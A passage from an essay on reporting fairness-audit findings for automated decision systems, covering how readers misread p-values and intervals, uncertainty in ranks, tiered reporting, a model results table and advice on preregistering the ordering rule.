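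In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2021) asked 33 practitioners on ten teams at three technology companies to plan how they would measure their system's performance separately for each demographic group. The teams struggled to choose metrics, decide which groups mattered most and find suitable data. The technical manager of a fraud-detection team said that "the customer defines what is the best metric". The customers were money-transfer companies, not the people whose transfers the system might wrongly label as fraud.

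Several teams considered using data from their own employees because they had nothing better. Such data can distort both orderings, and the standard error won't reflect this because it covers only the error from a finite sample. A gap measured among thousands of employees could have a very high z-score and still not exist among the system's real users. An audit report should therefore give the source of the data next to the results.

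*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) found that practitioners still defined fairness inconsistently and that their metrics varied widely between projects. Early- and mid-career practitioners also reported little involvement by managers. An auditor therefore can't assume that the people reading a list of findings know what it measures.

### How readers respond to p-values and intervals

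Printing a p-value beside each finding encourages readers to divide the list at 0.05. *Blinding Us to the Obvious?* (McShane and Gal, 2016) argues that training in significance testing may lead researchers to see evidence as falling into two classes instead of varying by degree. McShane and Gal asked academics about study results, including some who had published in leading medical and economics journals. According to Massive Science, both statisticians and other scientists answered quite differently depending on whether the p-value was below 0.05.

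A reader with this habit would treat C, with a p-value of 0.03, as a 15-point disparity and D, with a p-value of 0.09, as no disparity. But D's measured gap is 10 points larger than C's, and the standard error of that difference is 16 points. These results are not good evidence that the system treats group C worse than group D.

Confidence intervals avoid the cutoff but can make an effect look larger than it is. In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) recruited 2,400 people online and analysed the answers of the 1,743 who passed an attention check. Participants imagined competing to slide a boulder across ice for a prize of 250 "Ice Dollars", and could rent a better boulder. The standard boulder slid 100 metres on average and the better one 104. Individual slides varied so much that the better boulder would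 win only about 57% of the time, so renting it was worth about 18 Ice Dollars.

Some participants saw 95% confidence intervals for the two averages, which extended about 1 metre to either side. Others saw 95% prediction intervals, which show where individual slides would land and extended about 30 metres. People who saw the confidence intervals were willing to pay more for the better boulder and gave it a higher chance of winning. In a second experiment, redrawing the confidence intervals on the wider axis reduced the errors, but less than showing prediction intervals or an animation of individual slides did. Zhang, Heck and colleagues, in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, ran three preregistered experiments and concluded that even experts confuse the precision of an estimate with the variability of individual outcomes.

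Prediction intervals are not much use for yes-or-no decisions such as approvals, but the choice of axis matters just as much. A's two approval rates would look far apart on an axis from 49% to 51%, with narrow intervals that do not overlap, but would almost coincide on an axis from 0% to 100%. An auditor should plot all the findings on the same axis and also give the rates as counts, such as 495 and 500 approvals per 1,000 people.

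Readers may also ignore the intervals. In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) had people manage a fantasy sports team. Participants looked at charts of the team's predicted scores with and without a new player, estimated how often the player would improve the score, and decided whether to pay for the player. The charts showed the predicted scores as intervals, smooth curves, stacks of dots or animations, each with and without a mark for the average.

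Stacks of dots produced the least biased estimates, but other charts led to better decisions. Marking the average barely changed the estimates and in most cases made the decisions worse. Most participants reported judging by the distance between the two distributions, regardless of how spread out they were. Readers who judged a chart of audit findings this way would rank the findings by size. D would look worst because it is farthest from zero, however wide its interval.

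### A test with a fairness dashboard

None of those experiments used a fairness audit. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*. They built a dashboard called FairAware and tested it with 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. It shows how an algorithm that suggests vacancies treats different groups, using synthetic data with built-in biases. The home page displays the three groups with the worst overall scores, each combining four fairness metrics. This is a form of size ordering, but the researchers did not compare it with a confidence ordering or test how people read intervals.

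Participants chose an attribute and named the group that faced the most bias. Of the 70, 42 were right and 14 gave unclear answers, typically naming an attribute such as gender instead of a group such as women. Only four of the remaining 14 named the wrong group. Participants who spent longer on the task did better, but scores on a test of how the dashboard worked did not predict success. The median score on that test was only 43% after participants had used the dashboard. Their sense of how well they understood the dashboard correlated more strongly with their familiarity with fairness metrics (0.51) than with their test scores (0.26).

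Many participants could therefore find the worst-off group without understanding the metrics, because the dashboard pointed it out. They would probably have accepted a different group just as readily if the dashboard had used another rule. If so, the default order of a list strongly influences what people investigate, whatever caveats the auditor adds.

In a pilot with five people, participants overlooked the warnings about small groups, so Verheyden and colleagues hid the results for those groups and showed only the name, size and a "not enough data" label. This stops readers from taking D's 25-point gap at face value, and they can still see that the group exists. But it hides the reason for collecting more data about D. Where privacy allows, showing "5 of 20 approved, compared with 10 of 20" would be more useful.

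The researchers also suggest building short comprehension questions into such tools. A report with two orderings could include this question: "If the audit had covered ten times as many people in this finding's groups alone, and every gap had stayed the same, which of the finding's ranks might change?" Readers who answer "only the rank by confidence" have understood the main difference between the orderings.

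### Ranks have margins of error too

A rank looks exact, but an auditor calculates it from uncertain estimates. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, show how to calculate a confidence interval for it. Applied to audit findings ranked by size of gap, the basic method has two steps:

1. Calculate the difference between the finding's gap and every other gap, with intervals wide enough that all of them contain the true differences 95% of the time.
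2. Count how many other gaps are clearly larger and how many are clearly smaller, meaning that the interval for the difference excludes zero.

The possible ranks then run from

1 + number clearly larger

to

total number of findings − number clearly smaller

A to D form six pairs, so with a Bonferroni correction, a difference must exceed 2.64 standard errors to count as clear.

| Pair | Difference in gap (points) | Standard error (points) | Difference in standard errors |
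|---|---|---|---|
| B and A | 5.5 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| C and A | 14.5 | 6.9 | 2.1 |
| D and A | 24.5 | 14.8 | 1.7 |
| D and B | 19 | 14.9 | 1.3 |
| C and B | 9 | 7.1 | 1.3 |
| D and C | 10 | 16.3 | 0.6 |

Only B and A differ clearly. B could rank anywhere from 1 to 3 by size and A anywhere from 2 to 4, while C and D could have any rank.

The confidence ordering is no more stable. If the auditor repeated the audit with the same number of people, each z value would vary by about 1, so the difference between two z values has a standard error of about 1.4. Even A and D, with z values of 5.0 and 1.7, are only 2.3 standard errors apart.

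Two rankings can look equally authoritative when only one is informative. Mogstad and colleagues re-examined rankings of the 50 most populous US commuting zones by how well children from low-income families do later in life. On one measure, San Francisco came first, and its true rank was between 1 and 4. On another, which used only families who had moved between areas, Seattle came first but its true rank could have been anywhere from 1 to 44, and New Orleans came last but could have ranked anywhere from 3 to 50.

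People act on such rankings. A programme in Seattle and the surrounding county helped low-income families move to neighbourhoods in roughly the top third for estimated mobility. When Mogstad and colleagues analysed the 397 neighbourhoods, they could not rule out that even the one with the lowest estimate belonged in the top third. The reanalysis did not assess forecasts that the programme's designers had also made from other neighbourhood characteristics.

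Exact ranks are even harder to justify in long lists. To rank one finding among 267, an auditor must compare it with 266 others, and with that many comparisons a difference must exceed about 3.7 standard errors to be clear. At approval rates near 50%, two gaps would have to differ by about 8 percentage points with 2,000 people per group, and by about 37 points with 100 per group.

### When to use tiers

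If most findings could plausibly hold many different ranks, an auditor should report tiers instead of individual ranks. Coarse tiers can still preserve the main pattern. Kline and colleagues ranked the 76 first names in their hiring experiment by how often employers contacted applicants with each name. A complete ranking would have put an expected 28% of pairs in the wrong order. Sorting the names into two grades cut this to 7%, partly because names in the same grade are tied and so cannot be in the wrong order. The method did not use race, but 35 of the 53 names in the better grade were distinctively White, compared with 3 of the 23 in the other.

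The simplest way to sort findings into tiers is to compare each gap with the tolerance, which takes one comparison per finding instead of hundreds. With a tolerance of 2 points, B and C are above tolerance because their 90% intervals lie entirely above 2 points, and A is below tolerance because its interval lies entirely below 2 points. D is unresolved because its interval includes 2 points. With hundreds of findings, the auditor should also limit the expected share of flags that are false.

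### A model report for findings A to D

This table gives decision-makers both orderings and the information they need to question them. The brackets after each rank show the possible ranks. A ratio of 1 means equal approval rates, and lower values are worse for the group.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People per group | 500,000 | 2,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Approved in the group | 49.5% | 44% | 35% | 25% |
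| Approved in the reference group | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Gap (points) | 0.5 | 6 | 15 | 25 |
| 95% interval (points) | 0.3 to 0.7 | 2.9 to 9.1 | 1.5 to 28.5 | −4 to 54 |
| Ratio of approval rates | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Fewer approvals | 2,500 | 120 | 15 | 5 |
| Minimum detectable gap (points) | 0.3 | 4.4 | 19 | 41 |
| Rank by size | 4 (2–4) | 3 (1–3) | 2 (1–4) | 1 (1–4) |
| Rank by confidence | 1 (1–4) | 2 (1–4) | 3 (1–4) | 4 (1–4) |
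| Tier | Below tolerance | Above tolerance | Above tolerance | Unresolved |
| Next step | Review for total harm | Investigate | Investigate | Collect more data |

The note about the ratio is there because even specialists can lose track of which direction is bad. In FairAware, an impact ratio below 0.8 signals a problem, yet the paper's discussion calls it a misunderstanding to believe that a high ratio means fairness.

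In a real audit, the table would have one row per finding. The rows should appear by tier, because ordering them by any single ranking would influence which findings readers look at first. Readers should also be able to sort the table by either rank.

Of Fan and Wang's four recommendations, the one for C would probably be to collect more data. This is compatible with C's next step because their rule decides whether to change the system, which requires stronger evidence than opening an investigation does. For A, reviewers looking at total harm would consider whether 2,500 lost approvals justify a fix even though the gap is below the tolerance.

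For D, a recommendation to collect more data should state the sample size needed. If the true gap is 25 points, an audit needs about 50 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that the gap exceeds the tolerance. If the true gap is 10 points, it needs about 470 per group. The first target may be realistic for a small group even when the second is not.

A chart can show both orderings, with the gap on the horizontal axis and z on the vertical axis. A would be at the top left and D at the lower right, with B and C between them. Reading from top to bottom gives the ordering by confidence, and from right to left gives the ordering by size of gap. Findings with the same group size and similar approval rates lie near a straight line through the origin, and this line is steeper for larger groups, so readers can see when a finding ranks high in confidence mainly because its group is large.

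The chart should have a vertical line at the tolerance and a horizontal bar through each point showing its confidence interval. A line at z = 1.96 would do more harm than good, because it would separate C from D and encourage the all-or-nothing reading that McShane and Gal warn about. In a large audit, the vertical axis could stop at about 6, which is already enough to rule out chance, with higher values plotted at the top edge. Otherwise a finding with a z of 50 would squash the rest together.

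Each finding also needs a sentence that makes sense without the table:

- **A:** The system approves 495 of every 1,000 people in this group and 500 of every 1,000 in the reference group, a small but almost certain difference that adds up to about 2,500 fewer approvals.
- **B:** The system approves 44% of this group and 50% of the reference group, and the true gap is probably between 3 and 9 points.
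- **C:** The system approved 35 of 100 people in this group and 50 of 100 in the reference group, so there is probably a gap, but it could be anywhere from 1.5 to 28.5 points.
- **D:** The system approved 5 of 20 people in this group and 10 of 20 in the reference group, which is too few people to tell a serious gap from chance.

These sentences describe what the system did, not what the groups are like. Nightingale's *Unfair Comparisons* reports research suggesting that popular ways of charting social disparities can encourage stereotypes about the people shown. Although the research was on charts, a phrase such as "group C underperforms" could plausibly have the same effect.

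### Wordings to avoid

A clean result is especially easy to misdescribe. Roy and colleagues point out that it can mean there is no disparity, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test to detect anything. The printed output is the same in all three cases. Reporting the minimum detectable gap at least alerts readers to the problem of small groups.

| Avoid | Problem | Replacement |
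|---|---|---|
| "No disparity found" (D) | The audit could have missed a very large gap | "The result is unresolved. With 20 people per group, the audit could reliably detect only gaps of about 41 points or more." |
| "Highly significant disparity" (A) | Readers may take "significant" to mean large | "The gap is 0.5 points, and the data rule out chance as an explanation." |
| "Group D is treated worst" | D's rank is very uncertain | "Group D has the largest measured gap, but any of the four findings except A could have the largest true gap." |
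| "The system discriminates against group B" | The audit did not establish the cause | "The system approves group B less often. The audit did not examine why." |
| "Women are 2% less likely to be shortlisted" (Barcelona, mid-salary jobs) | It confuses percentage points with percent | "The service shortlisted 7.4% of women and 9.5% of men, a gap of 2 points." |

Jafta and colleagues say that auditors who use their method should report a failure to find unfairness as weak evidence of fairness, because the method caught only about one in five unfair cities in their realistic simulations. They also say that a positive finding does not prove what caused the disparity.

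### Why auditors should declare the ordering in advance

Suppose a company has the budget for two investigations. The confidence ordering puts A and B first, and the size ordering puts D and C first. The company can avoid investigating any one of these four findings by choosing the ordering that leaves it out. It can defend the confidence ordering as a way to avoid investigating chance differences, or the size ordering as a way to focus on the largest gaps.

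A combined rule can be manipulated in the same way. Ordering by the lower end of the confidence interval selects C and D at the 80% level, B and C at 95%, and B and A at 99%. A company that didn't want anyone to investigate C could move from 95% to 99% and describe the change as a stricter standard.

Jafta and colleagues recommend recording such choices in a time-stamped audit plan before anyone examines the outcomes, much as medical researchers register a clinical trial in advance. Their concern is how much geographical variation a fair system may show, but the argument applies equally to rankings. Besides the tolerance and the outcome, reference group and measure that go with it, the plan should specify:

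- the groups to compare, and the minimum size for reporting each one
- any limit on the total number of people affected
- the ordering rule and its confidence level
- how many findings the organisation will investigate.

Whoever controls the budget for investigations should sign the plan, or it may have no effect on what happens next. That person should not write it alone. The fraud detection team let its customers choose the metric, though their interests differed from those of the people the system might wrongly flag. Jafta and colleagues would have the regulator work with experts in the field and people affected by the decisions to decide who counts as comparable.

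A plan is less useful if the company has already seen the results. Because the company runs the system, it can calculate the gaps privately and then register whichever rule suits it. A regulator could make this harder by setting the ordering rule itself, or by requiring companies to keep last year's rule unless they explain the change. A company that changes its rule should publish the findings ranked under both the old and new rules. Jafta and colleagues similarly recommend that their audits report the verdict under slightly stricter and looser assumptions as well as the declared ones.

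A fixed rule can also miss an important finding that nobody anticipated, such as a moderate gap in decisions about emergency care. The plan should therefore let investigators add a finding to the list if they give a written reason, but not let them remove one that the rule selected.
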